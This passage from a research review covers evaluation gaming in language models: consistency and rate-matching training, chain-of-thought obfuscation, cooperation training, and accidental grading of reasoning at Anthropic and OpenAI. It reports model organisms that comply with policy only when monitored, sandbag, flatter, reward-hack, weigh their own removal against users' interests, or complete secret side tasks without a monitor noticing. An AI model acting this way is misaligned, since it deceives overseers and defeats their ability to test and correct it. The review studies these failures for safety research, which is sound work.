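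| Questions used in training | 2,048, plus 2,048 ordinary instructions | 64 |
| Responses used in training | 4,096 | 16,384 |

BCT did better than rate matching on the training cue, but rate matching generalised at least as well. BCT failed to help GPT-OSS on the held-out cues mainly because it made the model more sycophantic on one of them. For that cue, the researchers presented a wrong answer as the model's own and then asked it to explain its reasoning.

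The results on mentioning the cue matter more for evaluation awareness. BCT taught the models not to mention kinds of cue that were absent from training. To check whether fine-tuning alone caused this, the researchers also ran BCT with pairs of identical clean prompts instead of pairing a clean prompt with a cued one. Those models mentioned cues about as often as before, so the effect came from training models to respond to cued prompts as they had to clean ones.

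The researchers compared only one response with the cue and one without it, so some of the answer switches may have been chance. This could exaggerate the obfuscation, because chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches as training makes a cue less influential, and a model has less reason to mention a cue that didn't affect it. But rate matching reduced switching on Llama's held-out cues by about as much as BCT did, without a significant fall in mentions, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The researchers also counted even oblique references to a cue as mentions. A monitor that didn't know what the cue was would have missed some of these, so BCT may have reduced practical monitorability by less than the fall in mentions suggests.

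Rate matching needed far fewer questions but four times as many responses. That may be a reasonable trade-off when realistic prompts are scarce, as they are for evaluation gaming. However, each response in a long agent task would take much more compute than an answer to an exam question.

The experiments tested sycophancy in two small models rather than evaluation gaming. A user's hint is easy to add to a question or remove, and everyone can agree on what the model should do with it. But the signs of a test are often spread throughout the prompt, and a developer can't be sure any prompt is free of them.

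### Which rate should move

The developer can use any prompt or group of related prompts as the reference for rate matching, so a clean prompt isn't strictly necessary. For the hypothetical model with rates of 10% and 40%, the choice of reference determines what the training accomplishes.

If the deployment-like prompts are the reference, training acts on the test-like ones. A misbehaving response to a test earns +0.27 and a clean one −0.03, so the developer deliberately rewards misbehaviour under test. If this works, the model misbehaves on 40% of test-like prompts, as it does with real users. This makes the tests informative but doesn't improve the model. The developer could then do ordinary safety training and might be able to tell whether it helped.

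The developer wouldn't have to release such a model. They could keep it for testing and run it alongside the original on new evaluations. If the matched copy misbehaved much more than the original, the original might be gaming those evaluations. That would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove gaming, because rewarding misbehaviour could have made the copy misbehave more in general.

When the test-like prompts are the reference, training tries to lower the rate on the deployment-like prompts from 40% to 10%. Only this direction could help users directly, and only if the improvement carries over from the developer's imitations to real conversations. If it doesn't, users still see 40% while both of the developer's measurements show 10%. Failure in this direction therefore does more damage than in the other, because the developer no longer sees the gap that warned of a problem and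 has no reason to keep looking.

The developer could also pull both rates towards their average, which is 25% here. Imran and colleagues suggest this option when no prompt is a natural reference. The tests would be more representative, but the developer would have rewarded misbehaviour in one half of the data and penalised it in the other, so there seems little reason to prefer this for a clearly harmful behaviour. It makes more sense for something like the tone or length of answers, where neither rate is obviously right.

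Another difficulty is that the reference rate can change during training. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so rewarding misbehaviour in tests could also raise misbehaviour on the deployment-like prompts, say from 40% to 50%. The target would then rise to 50%. Rate matching has an optional extra reward to counter this. It has the same form but compares each reference rate with its own value before training. Imran and colleagues left it off in all their experiments. In their data the cue pointed to a random wrong answer, so nothing in the clean prompt could lead the model to that answer in particular. With evaluation gaming, the developer would probably need the extra reward, and nobody has published a test of it for that use.

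### When the model takes every prompt for a test

All of these options depend on the model treating some of the deployment-like prompts as real. If it takes every training prompt for a test, it misbehaves on 10% of both kinds of prompt, so there is no difference for the reward to correct.

Partial recognition causes much of the same problem. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the deployment-like prompts as tests. Its measured rate on them is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%, so the gap is 3 points instead of 30. With 128 responses per prompt, chance alone typically produces a difference of about that size. The developer could still detect the gap by averaging over many prompts, but would conclude that the problem was minor.

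Training towards the test rate could also increase evaluation awareness. On a deployment-like prompt, the model gets the same positive reward whether it behaves well because it suspects a test or for good reasons. If it behaves well more often when it is suspicious, training reinforces suspicion of deployment-like prompts. The gap in behaviour then closes, but the model has become better at distinguishing the developer's imitations from real deployment.

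The obvious remedy is to build the deployment-like half of each pair from a real conversation, as Williams and colleagues did for their forecasts, and the test-like half by adding signs of a test to a copy. Rate matching can use these pairs, or groups of several versions with weaker and stronger signs. But a developer who adds crude signs, such as an announcement that an audit is under way, may only teach the model to ignore announcements. Real conversations are also most useful for chat. The misbehaviour that worries developers most, such as sabotage by an agent with access to a company's systems, is rare in past traffic and hard to stage convincingly.

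### Consistency between hypothetical and real scenes

Tim Hua, who built the type-hint organism with colleagues, also wrote *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, which favours consistency training between openly hypothetical scenes and realistic ones. For example, a prompt might ask the model to imagine that it could steal money and nobody would ever know, and training would require the model to behave the same way when such a scene appeared to be real.

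Hua starts with hypotheticals because he thinks recognising a test can be useful to a model in training. Working out that a prompt is an alignment test reveals what kind of answer will earn a reward, so he doubts that more realistic training scenes would remove the habit of recognising tests. He wants the answer to "what situation am I in?" to matter less and the model to "be a good AI in all situations", though he isn't very confident in the plan.

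Jannes Elstner, a researcher at Apollo Research who later helped develop rate matching, raised both of the objections in the replies. The first was that BCT could teach a model to keep what it knows about its situation out of its reasoning. Elstner thinks it is reasonable to train a model to ignore a user's opinion about a maths problem, since the opinion has no bearing on the answer, whereas a statement that a scene is hypothetical is true information about the model's situation. He worries most that the model might generalise from the training and leave out a whole category of such facts. He concedes that this case isn't entirely distinct from sycophancy, since in both the developer has decided that some feature of the prompt should not affect behaviour.

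Rate matching develops his suggestion to reward only the final action. The sycophancy results suggest that it preserves much more of what a model writes about a cue than BCT does.

The second objection is the zero-gap problem, and rewarding only the action doesn't solve it. Elstner adds that the developer would then have to run this very suspicious model on later evaluations that looked different, and hope it was aware to just the right degree for the results to show whether it behaves the same in and out of tests. Hua also asked Claude Opus 4.5 for its opinion of the plan, and it raised the related concern that if the hypothetical scenes are recognisable as training data, the model may learn to behave well when a prompt is obviously training, which only moves the problem.

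One advantage of Hua's plan is that the developer has to make only half of the scenarios convincing, because the model is supposed to know that the other half are hypothetical. But convincing scenarios are hard to make, and if the model recognises that they aren't real, the plan fails in the same way as any other consistency training. The effect of the training would also have to carry over from scenarios that seem real to ones that are real, and no published experiment has tested whether it does.

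### How a reward on outputs can change the reasoning

Elstner described mentioning an evaluation hint as neutral when the reward depends only on the action. That is true of the reward formula, but training can still change the reasoning indirectly. *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2025), cited by Imran and colleagues, identifies two ways this can happen. First, the same model writes the reasoning and the answer, so learning to write answers that look safe may generalise to its reasoning. Second, reasoning that looks safe makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

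The second route is a particular concern for evaluation gaming, where the thought "this is a test" is supposed to change the behaviour. Suppose, for simplicity, that the hypothetical model's 1,000 responses to test-like prompts are all to the same prompt, and that the developer is pulling the test rate up towards 40%, so that misbehaviour earns +0.27 and good behaviour −0.03.

| Response to a test-like prompt | Misbehave | Behave well | Average reward |
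|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions a test | 4 | 196 | −0.024 |
| Reasoning doesn't mention one | 96 | 704 | +0.006 |

Training would therefore make mentions of a test rarer, even though no judge read the reasoning. A response that suspects a test and behaves well earns −0.03 whether or not it mentions the suspicion, so the reward doesn't directly favour concealment. But responses that don't mention a test misbehave more often and so earn more on average. The developer couldn't tell from the transcripts whether the model had come to think about tests less, which is the desired effect, or only to write about them less.

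Imran and colleagues say that rate matching may constrain a property of the reasoning that is closely tied to the rewarded behaviour. This may be why GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less often even after rate matching. Before training, a developer could measure how strongly mentions of a test predict the behaviour, as in the table. A reward on outputs should have little effect on the mentions if they hardly predict the behaviour. If they predict it well, the developer should expect fewer mentions after training and should not count the drop as evidence of less awareness.

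They also suggest rewarding the model for mentioning cues it has detected. This would counteract the loss, but it would make the chain of thought a training target. A model rewarded for writing "this may be a test" might write it even when the thought plays no part in its decision, so the developer could no longer treat the statement as independent evidence.

### Making an existing fault consistent

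A model can behave consistently and still behave badly. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 model organisms with known faults, built from open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After BCT, reward hacking fell by an average of 48.5 percentage points and emergent misalignment fell by 17.5, but sycophancy rose by 10.0. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model picks up from narrow training, such as training on examples of risky financial advice.

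Sycophancy rose unevenly after BCT, and it fell in 7 of the 20 runs. The evidence is more convincing across all the methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers, where only a quarter of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. Activation consistency training made it worse in nearly every run.

BCT worked less well on these organisms because their responses to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, and BCT copied that fault. The researchers had made the organisms sycophantic by training them to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, after which they confirmed wrong answers too. Irpan, Turner and colleagues got better results against sycophancy because they started with ordinary models, which usually answer clean prompts well.

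The researchers also suggest that a fault is more likely to survive consistency training if it takes a similar form everywhere. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of agreement and praise, while reward hacking varied widely between outputs. They didn't test scheming, but they expect it to be coherent and goal-directed, which would make it more like sycophancy, though this is a guess. The evidence is also less alarming for released models. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning, but had almost no average effect in the instruction-tuned versions.

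Training on a gap can therefore go wrong even if the model never recognises a test. If a developer matches test behaviour to deployment behaviour by copying deployment responses, 40% of the copied responses contain the misbehaviour. If the developer copies test responses instead, 10% do, unless the developer filters them out. Rate matching doesn't copy responses, but its target is the reference rate, so it can reduce the misbehaviour from 40% to 10% but no further.

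Training can also have side effects on behaviour it didn't target. Before consistency training, the organisms scored 0.003 on a benchmark of harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards they averaged 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who removes a difference in behaviour would need to repeat the other safety tests before concluding that the model has improved.

### When every rewarded episode is a monitored one

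Leaving the gap alone and relying on ordinary training also carries a risk, because ordinary training can widen a gap. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found this in *Training Natural Schemers*, using a model organism based on the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. They wanted a model organism that normal training could plausibly have produced, so they never showed it an example of scheming or described scheming to it.

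The researchers gave the model four traits instead. It aims to help as many people as possible over time, and values its own survival only as a means to that end. It treats rules as useful tools, not obligations. It acts on probabilities, without assuming the worst. It understands how oversight works. They taught it the first three traits mainly through about 11,000 generated documents, none of which mentioned oversight. It learned the fourth from 100 example tasks in which the model acted the same way whether or not anyone was monitoring it.

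The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model in jobs where company policy conflicts with helping the user. In the sales job, the policy is to push the expensive plan on every customer, including those who need only the free one. In the coding job, the model must skip the type checks for users who don't pay. In the third job, which the researchers call sandbag, it must withhold answers on certain sensitive topics or pass the question to a weaker model. A file in each environment shows whether the session is monitored, and according to the policy document, a reviewer who finds a violation can halt the deployment.

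The researchers rewarded the model for the quality of its work and for complying with the policy, but only in monitored sessions. Always complying therefore earned the same reward as complying only when watched. To see which behaviour the model had learned, the researchers measured the oversight flip, which is the compliance rate in monitored sessions minus the rate in unmonitored ones.

| Job | Oversight flip before | Oversight flip after | Compliance involves reasoning about oversight, before | The same, after |
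|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 points | 95 points | 11% | 99–100% |
| Coding | 1 point | 61 points | 2% | 97–99% |
| Sandbag | 18 points | 43 points | 26% | 92–99% |

The flips after training are averages over four runs, which varied widely. One coding run stopped early with a flip of only 2 points. In an example from before the reinforcement learning, the model writes that the free plan suits a nonprofit but that a reviewer is watching. It then compares the harm of overcharging the nonprofit with the harm to future customers if the company takes the model out of service. Compliance earned a reward, and this kind of reasoning often led to compliance under monitoring, so training reinforced both.

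Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also trained a control version that had learned about oversight but had none of the other traits. It developed no such flip in two of the jobs and some in the third, where it seemed to be following the policy rather than reasoning about reviewers. Reinforcement learning alone therefore did not cause the flip. It amplified a small tendency that the earlier training had created and put no pressure on the model to lose it. The result replicated fully in one other open-weight model and partially in a second, but not in the Nemotron models the researchers tried.

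The researchers built the organism to make the effect likely, so it provides limited evidence about production models. They chose traits that they expected to produce this behaviour, and for each job they chose the wording that produced the most reasoning of this kind. Training lasted only 20 steps, and in some coding and sandbag runs the flip had already begun to shrink, so longer training might have produced unconditional compliance. The learned behaviour carried over between all three jobs but not to an independent test of whether the model would misreport a recommendation to replace it. On that test, the model misreported less often after reinforcement learning than before.

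The cue was also the presence of a reviewer, rather than signs that the scenario was a test. The researchers found almost no evaluation awareness in the organism, so it seems to have believed that its customers were real. Oversight flips and evaluation gaming are closely related, but a model could show one without the other.

In this experiment, a reward that depended only on outcomes drastically changed the model's reasoning, which supports the warning about spillover. But the reasoning became more open. After training, the model broke the policy without giving a reason in at most 1% of cases, compared with 8% to 26% before. A developer who had kept the chain of thought out of training could have read the strategy in almost any transcript. They could not have detected it from the reward alone, and the researchers doubt that the standard safety benchmarks they ran would have led a developer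 to reject the model.

Rate matching would address the flaw in this setup by including unmonitored sessions in training. If a sales model complied in 95% of monitored sessions and no unmonitored ones, using the monitored rate as the reference would leave a gap of 95 points to correct. At first, however, p and T would both be zero in every unmonitored session, making the reward −(0 − 0.95) × (0 − 0) = 0. The model would learn nothing, even though the gap was at its largest, until it complied in an unmonitored session by chance. Rate matching also makes sense only if the developer wants the monitored behaviour. In the sales job, that behaviour is selling people a plan they don't need, and raising the unmonitored rate to match would extend it to every customer.

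## Experiments that teach models to cooperate with evaluation

Rate matching and most of the other training methods so far score the model on a behavioural gap, a judge's verdict or a probe. In *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* (2026), Li and Turner use none of these signals in training. They instead try to make models evaluation-cooperative, which means that a model helps evaluators form accurate beliefs about how it behaves in deployment. A cooperative model may recognise a test and say so, but it still acts as it would with a real user.

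The experiments used two methods to teach cooperation: fine-tuning on synthetic documents that present cooperation with evaluators as a fact about the model, and a system prompt that asks for cooperation without changing the weights. Neither method puts a signal of evaluation awareness into the loss or the reward, so neither directly pushes the model to make the signal look better. A developer could still add that pressure by accident by rewriting the documents until the gap closed.

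### How this differs from hiding the test and from teaching good behaviour

Realistic tests and steering both try to control what the model believes about its situation. The researchers think this will get harder as models improve, because a capable model may find out that it is in a test in ways nobody predicted. For some tests, developers also have no real usage to copy. Chief executives, for example, don't share their conversations, so a staged request from one will probably look artificial. A misaligned model that knew this could behave well in every coding task and misbehave only in work that developers can't imitate. If the model wanted to cooperate, the test wouldn't have to fool it. The researchers hope that this motivation won't be much harder to instil in smarter models.

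Cooperation is also different from good behaviour. The hypothetical model that misbehaves on 10% of test-like prompts and 40% of deployment-like ones would misbehave on 40% of both if it became cooperative. Rate matching can aim for the same result, but unlike cooperation documents, it needs some prompts that the model believes are real and has to reward misbehaviour in tests. In the experiments, cooperation documents tended to close the gap by raising the rate of misbehaviour in responses that mentioned a test towards the rate in other responses. A developer who uses them should therefore expect worse test results, and would still have to fix the behaviour that the tests reveal.

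Teaching good behaviour on test-like material can make the tests less informative. Anthropic trained a model to act well in ethical dilemmas similar to its agentic misalignment evaluation, which stages scenarios where a model can blackmail someone, leak information or cause a death. Misalignment fell on that evaluation but not on held-out auditing measures. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Training on fictional stories about admirable AIs generalised better, as did training on documents about *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models. These results give some support to training on documents, although these documents taught good conduct in general rather than cooperation with tests.

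### What the experiments found

Two of the experiments used the model organism that Hua and colleagues trained to write type hints for evaluators and emoji for real users. The researchers measured type hints on coding questions and emoji on ordinary chat requests. They compared training on cooperation documents with prompting, steering, and training on documents about unrelated facts. The unrelated documents were a needed control because any further training might disturb a habit learned in earlier training. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

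| | Type hints | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 51.5 (45.5–57.5) | 47.8 (43.4–52.2) |
| Unrelated documents | 40.2 (34.1–46.4) | 60.1 (56.2–64.0) |
| Cooperation prompt | 8.9 (2.1–15.6) | 23.3 (19.1–27.7) |
| Cooperation documents | 6.3 (0.1–13.1) | 5.2 (2.3–8.0) |
| Steering | 2.2 (0.1–5.7) | 12.2 (9.2–15.2) |

The unrelated documents lowered the type-hint gap by about 12 points and raised the emoji gap by about the same amount. The cooperation documents lowered both gaps by more than 40 points, so their content clearly mattered. Steering did slightly better than the cooperation documents on type hints, though the intervals overlap, and worse on emoji, where the intervals don't overlap.

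The remaining figures come from the agentic misalignment scenarios. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a gap of 5.0 points after training on unrelated documents and 0.3 after training on cooperation documents. A third version, trained on documents saying that it wanted to sabotage evaluations, had a gap of 15.5 points, though the researchers later gave the figure as 20. The gap shrank or grew depending on what the documents said, which is good evidence that the model had absorbed their message.

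The evidence from prompts is less tidy. The researchers also gave three models a prompt with the opposite message, as a control.

| | No prompt | Cooperation prompt | Anti-cooperation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 47.2 | 14.9 | 37.4 |
| GLM-5 | 18.9 | 1.2 | 16.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The cooperation prompt narrowed the gap much more than the anti-cooperation prompt did on Claude Opus 4 and on GLM-5, an open-weight model. But on GLM-5's successor, GLM-5.1, the anti-cooperation prompt also closed nearly the whole gap. It didn't widen the gap in any of the three models. GLM-5.1 may have reacted to being told anything about evaluations. A small gap also doesn't show how much a model misbehaves.

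The researchers first reported that cooperation training closed 70% to 100% of the gap in five of eight settings, and later that it did so in five of seven. In the other two, cooperation documents did about as well as unrelated documents or a cooperation prompt. The researchers don't know whether the problem lies in how they trained and measured cooperation, the evaluations, or the idea itself, and they call the methods promising but not yet reliable. No independent group seems to have published a replication.

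### What the gap leaves out

The gap in these experiments is not the behavioural gap between test-like and deployment-like prompts. The researchers calculated

P(misbehaves | states awareness) − P(misbehaves | doesn't state awareness)

For the organism, "misbehaves" means using type hints or emoji. In the agentic scenarios, a model that games the test misbehaves less when it says it is being tested. This would make the difference negative, so the tables presumably report its absolute value.

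The formula leaves out behaviour in deployment. The hypothetical model misbehaved in 2% of the test-like responses that mentioned a test and 12% of those that didn't, a gap of 10 points, while its behavioural gap was 30 points. If cooperation training raised the 2% to 12% and changed nothing else, the researchers' measure would fall to zero, suggesting that the model had stopped gaming altogether. But the model would still misbehave on only 12% of test-like prompts, compared with 40% of deployment-like ones.

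The measure misses this because it counts silent gaming as normal behaviour. If a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour without saying so, its response is grouped with those meant to show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. This is a real possibility in model organisms of this type, because their test behaviour partly persisted when UK AISI and Montoya and colleagues removed the statements of awareness by resampling.

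Donnelly and colleagues provide a more extreme case. When they told their model organism that it was being evaluated, it printed its sign for a recognised test on 94.3% of one set of harmful requests, up from 5.0%, but mentioned evaluation about as rarely as before. Sorting responses by whether they mentioned evaluation would therefore have misclassified almost every recognised test. They had trained the organism to keep mentions of evaluation out of its reasoning, so the result shows how badly the measure can fail but not how often it does.

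The measure can also improve without any change in what the model does. Cooperation documents are about evaluation, so they may lead a model to mention evaluation more often. Suppose training added a remark about testing to 400 of the hypothetical model's 800 silent responses, chosen at random, and 48 of those 400 involved misbehaviour. Of the 600 responses with a remark, 52 would now involve misbehaviour, or 8.7%, and the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 3.3. To rule this out, a developer would need to know how often the model mentions tests before and after training, and the rate of misbehaviour in each group.

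Some models rarely make the statements that the measure requires. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness disappeared even in capable models once the researchers removed the system prompt's instructions to reflect. The gap's size, or even its existence, may therefore depend on a few lines of the prompt.

Cooperation training thus avoids optimising against the chain of thought, but the evidence that it worked relies heavily on the chain of thought. A developer who had already trained away statements of awareness could hardly use this measure. The measure may also make steering look better than it is. The researchers found that steering against evaluation awareness made the reasoning a less faithful account of the model's behaviour, so the 2.2-point gap on type hints is less reliable than its narrow interval suggests. Prompted models sometimes recited the cooperation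 policy without following it. The researchers say that their documents produced more cooperative and more faithful reasoning than either steering or prompting, and their analysis of the models' internals suggests that the models had absorbed the reasoning behind cooperation.

The researchers acknowledge that models can game evaluations without mentioning them in their reasoning, and they suggest using probes or activation oracles to detect this unspoken awareness. Neither method reliably predicted the sign in Donnelly and colleagues' model organism. For now, a developer could learn more from the ordinary behavioural gap, which doesn't depend on what the model mentions in its reasoning. Cooperation training doesn't use that gap, so the gap could serve as a held-out signal.

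### Whether cooperation would survive stronger goals

One objection is that only an aligned model would help its evaluators, which would make cooperation as hard to achieve as alignment itself. The researchers reply that a disposition can be specific to a context. A jailbreak can get a model to help someone hack a bank, even though it generally wouldn't, because enough cues in one conversation can override its usual tendencies. Similarly, a broadly misaligned model might have a strong tendency to cooperate whenever it recognises an evaluation.

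One critic doubts that the urge to cooperate would be strong enough. He compares it to corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Developers can get a weak version of either property by describing it in documents or prompts, but they can't optimise for it directly. Long reinforcement learning may favour a model that pursues its goals coherently, and so train away a weak disposition that gets in the way. Training environments also tend to resemble evaluations, so the urge to cooperate would probably be active during training, and training could then weaken it. The critic expects this to be a serious problem once AIs surpass human programmers. He is more hopeful about misalignment that a model picks up from reading about misaligned AIs.

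He also points out that the researchers' argument would extend to untrusted monitoring, in which developers use a model they don't trust to check another model's work. If a local urge can make a misaligned model honest with its evaluators, a similar one should be able to make it honest as a monitor. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has reason to doubt the claim about evaluations too.

The experiments hardly test this disagreement. The cooperation documents still had their effect when the researchers told three of the trained models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and when the evaluation prompts were in other languages. But type hints and emoji serve no goal, so the model organism loses nothing by using them consistently. RogueQwen would be a harder case. It flatters under test to protect its drive to keep itself running, and to cooperate it would have to reveal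 that drive to people who could remove it.

Training on documents may also be unusually good at removing a habit that came largely from documents. Another commentator suggests that document training mainly changes what a model believes about the character it plays, whereas reinforcement learning may build test-gaming into general skills, such as following a plan, that every character would share. Researchers could test this by taking a model that plays several characters, training only one of them with each method, and measuring how much the others change. If the commentator is right, a production model could sincerely describe itself as cooperative and still game its tests because of a learned skill.

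Claude may already have been taught to cooperate with evaluation. Anthropic says that the constitution plays a crucial role in training, and the constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not someone is testing it. The critic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 believes it cooperates with evaluations, yet evaluation awareness remains a concern in Claude models. He concludes that a prompt, or more documents than Anthropic already uses, probably won't be a scalable solution. The researchers, who were partly inspired by that part of the constitution, answer that nobody knows how deeply Opus holds this belief or how much it would game evaluations without it. They expect documents aimed specifically at cooperation to reduce gaming somewhat further. Their published results don't resolve the disagreement, because they tested Claude only with a prompt, and on the older Opus 4.

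The critic sees more promise in a narrower use, in which the developer fine-tunes a model to cooperate just before the evaluations, much as one might steer it during a test. The researchers had assumed that the developer would release the model trained on the documents, so the tested model and the released model would have the same weights. A developer who trained only a copy for testing would have to show that the copy still behaves like the model they release. They couldn't assume that it does, because training on unrelated documents alone moved the model organism's gaps by about 12 points.

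## Production models whose reasoning was graded by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward when they train models with reinforcement learning, but both have found that they included it by mistake. These errors are the closest thing to a full-scale test of this principle, on models the companies later released. They make poor experiments because there is usually no otherwise identical model trained without the error to compare with.

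### The errors at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports the largest known error of this kind. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical fault gave the code that calculates the reward access to the model's reasoning. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The fault also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

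If the code only checks a final answer against the correct one, the reasoning doesn't affect the reward, even when the code has access to it. The fault may therefore have put pressure on the reasoning in much less than 8% of episodes. But in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score responses by how much people would probably like them, and these could lower a response's score because of something in its reasoning.

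Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. The table lists these incidents, the later error, and a similar error at OpenAI.

| Models | Training exposed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | – | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid exposure |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end | Technical error |
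| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes | A separate technical error |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of episodes | A grader had access to the reasoning |

Anthropic doesn't know how much the 8% error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. On a second test of the same kind, it did about as well as Opus 4.6.

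The error can't easily explain that rise by itself, since Opus 4.6 had the same error and still scored close to zero. Mythos Preview is also much more capable, which might have been enough to cause the rise. In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and its performance didn't suffer. That is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but a model that left a thought out of its reasoning would also pass.

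### Redwood's criticism

Redwood's main complaint is that Anthropic, after noticing the first error in Opus 4.6, should have changed its procedures so that it could not accidentally grade reasoning again. The second error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models. Redwood fears that similar mistakes could be fatal with more capable models, especially once AIs do most of the development work and people check less of it.

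Catching the larger error should have taken little work. Redwood suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives. With 8% of episodes exposed, the chance that none of the 100 would show the error is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier error, so Redwood proposes extra checks near the end of training, a stage that may have more influence on the final model. A developer can also change only the reasoning in a saved transcript and see whether the reward changes. Redwood guesses that finding the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a reasonably reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks.

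These estimates come from outsiders who are openly speculating about how Anthropic organises its work. Redwood also grants that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview relied little on the chain of thought, so the incidents may not be typical of Anthropic's work on safety measures it considers more central. Anthropic had itself conceded that the errors it found in its training and other processes reflected a standard of rigour that would be too low for more capable models.

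### The error at OpenAI

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when reasoning had been graded, ran it on past training runs, and found that OpenAI had accidentally graded reasoning too. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The graders were language models that read transcripts and gave scores, which helped to determine the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account.

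OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning or other observable traces. It argued that seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the affected graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the monitorability score was again unaffected.

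### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI's score comes from tests in which a second model, the monitor, reads a model's reasoning and answers a question about what the model did. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) describes three kinds of test. In the first, the researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether it influenced the answer. In the second, the monitor identifies steps the model took, such as which theorem it used in a proof. In the third, the monitor predicts a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

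The score, called g-mean², is in its basic form the share of true cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the true cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Reasoning can score well without being a full record of the model's thinking. If a model skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, the monitor can still follow the reasoning because it can fill in that step itself.

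Tests with hints are vulnerable to noise. OpenAI has the model answer each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and originally kept every problem where the model gave the hinted answer more often with the hint. Even if the hint does nothing, this will happen by chance on nearly half of the problems. The monitor then has no influence to find on those problems, and its failure to find one looks like a loss of monitorability.

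This happened during one large training run, when the score on a sandbagging test seemed to fall. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the answers to decide whether a hint had a clear effect on a problem, and calculate the score only from the other 40%. With this correction, fewer than a tenth of the problems still qualified after about 600 training steps, too few to report a score. The hints had largely stopped influencing the model, so it had little sandbagging left to hide.

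### Why "no clear reduction" is weaker than "no effect"

Redwood's reviewer agrees with most of OpenAI's analysis and says the analysis removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The evidence rules out a large effect, but a small change in the rewards could still have mattered because OpenAI applied it over a vast amount of training.

To test the graders, OpenAI compared one that saw the reasoning with one that didn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. The reviewer thinks the graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time. If so, the comparison couldn't detect a grader whose scores changed in 1% of cases because of the reasoning.

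For example, suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a misaligned wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader penalized it only in those episodes. That would be about 15 episodes per million. (The review gives 150, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing the rest of its reasoning, and the monitorability score would not change.

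Whether so few episodes could teach a model anything depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. The reviewer guesses that the run might have used ten trillion tokens. If so, and if a grader's scores depended on the reasoning in 1% of the affected 1.5%, the model would have trained on 1.5 billion such tokens, possibly more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly this pressure damages reasoning.

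OpenAI tested this by deliberately grading reasoning and measuring whether properties such as how confident it sounded changed. All but one of the experiments graded reasoning in more samples than had been affected for any released model, and the measured properties did not change substantially. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, but he thinks a habit of occasionally admitting to bad intentions might be more fragile than a confident tone, and he would like OpenAI to test for that directly.

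He thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying things. Even if it did, he expects the reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do damage, because the model would probably need to think about it. The training would more likely hide evidence about the model's goals when it isn't acting on them.

His confidence also depends on trusting OpenAI. Company staff told him they considered the power-seeking example unlikely but could not share their reasons. They added answers to his most important questions before publishing their report. He says the report would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people.

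### What the incidents show about evaluation awareness

There seems to be no public evidence that any of the affected graders penalised models for mentioning that they might be in a test. None seems to have been designed to do so, since Anthropic's faulty environments were for ordinary work. A grader that read the reasoning could still have given a lower score for a remark such as "this is probably a test", perhaps because it looked irrelevant or made the model seem less sincere, but that is speculation.

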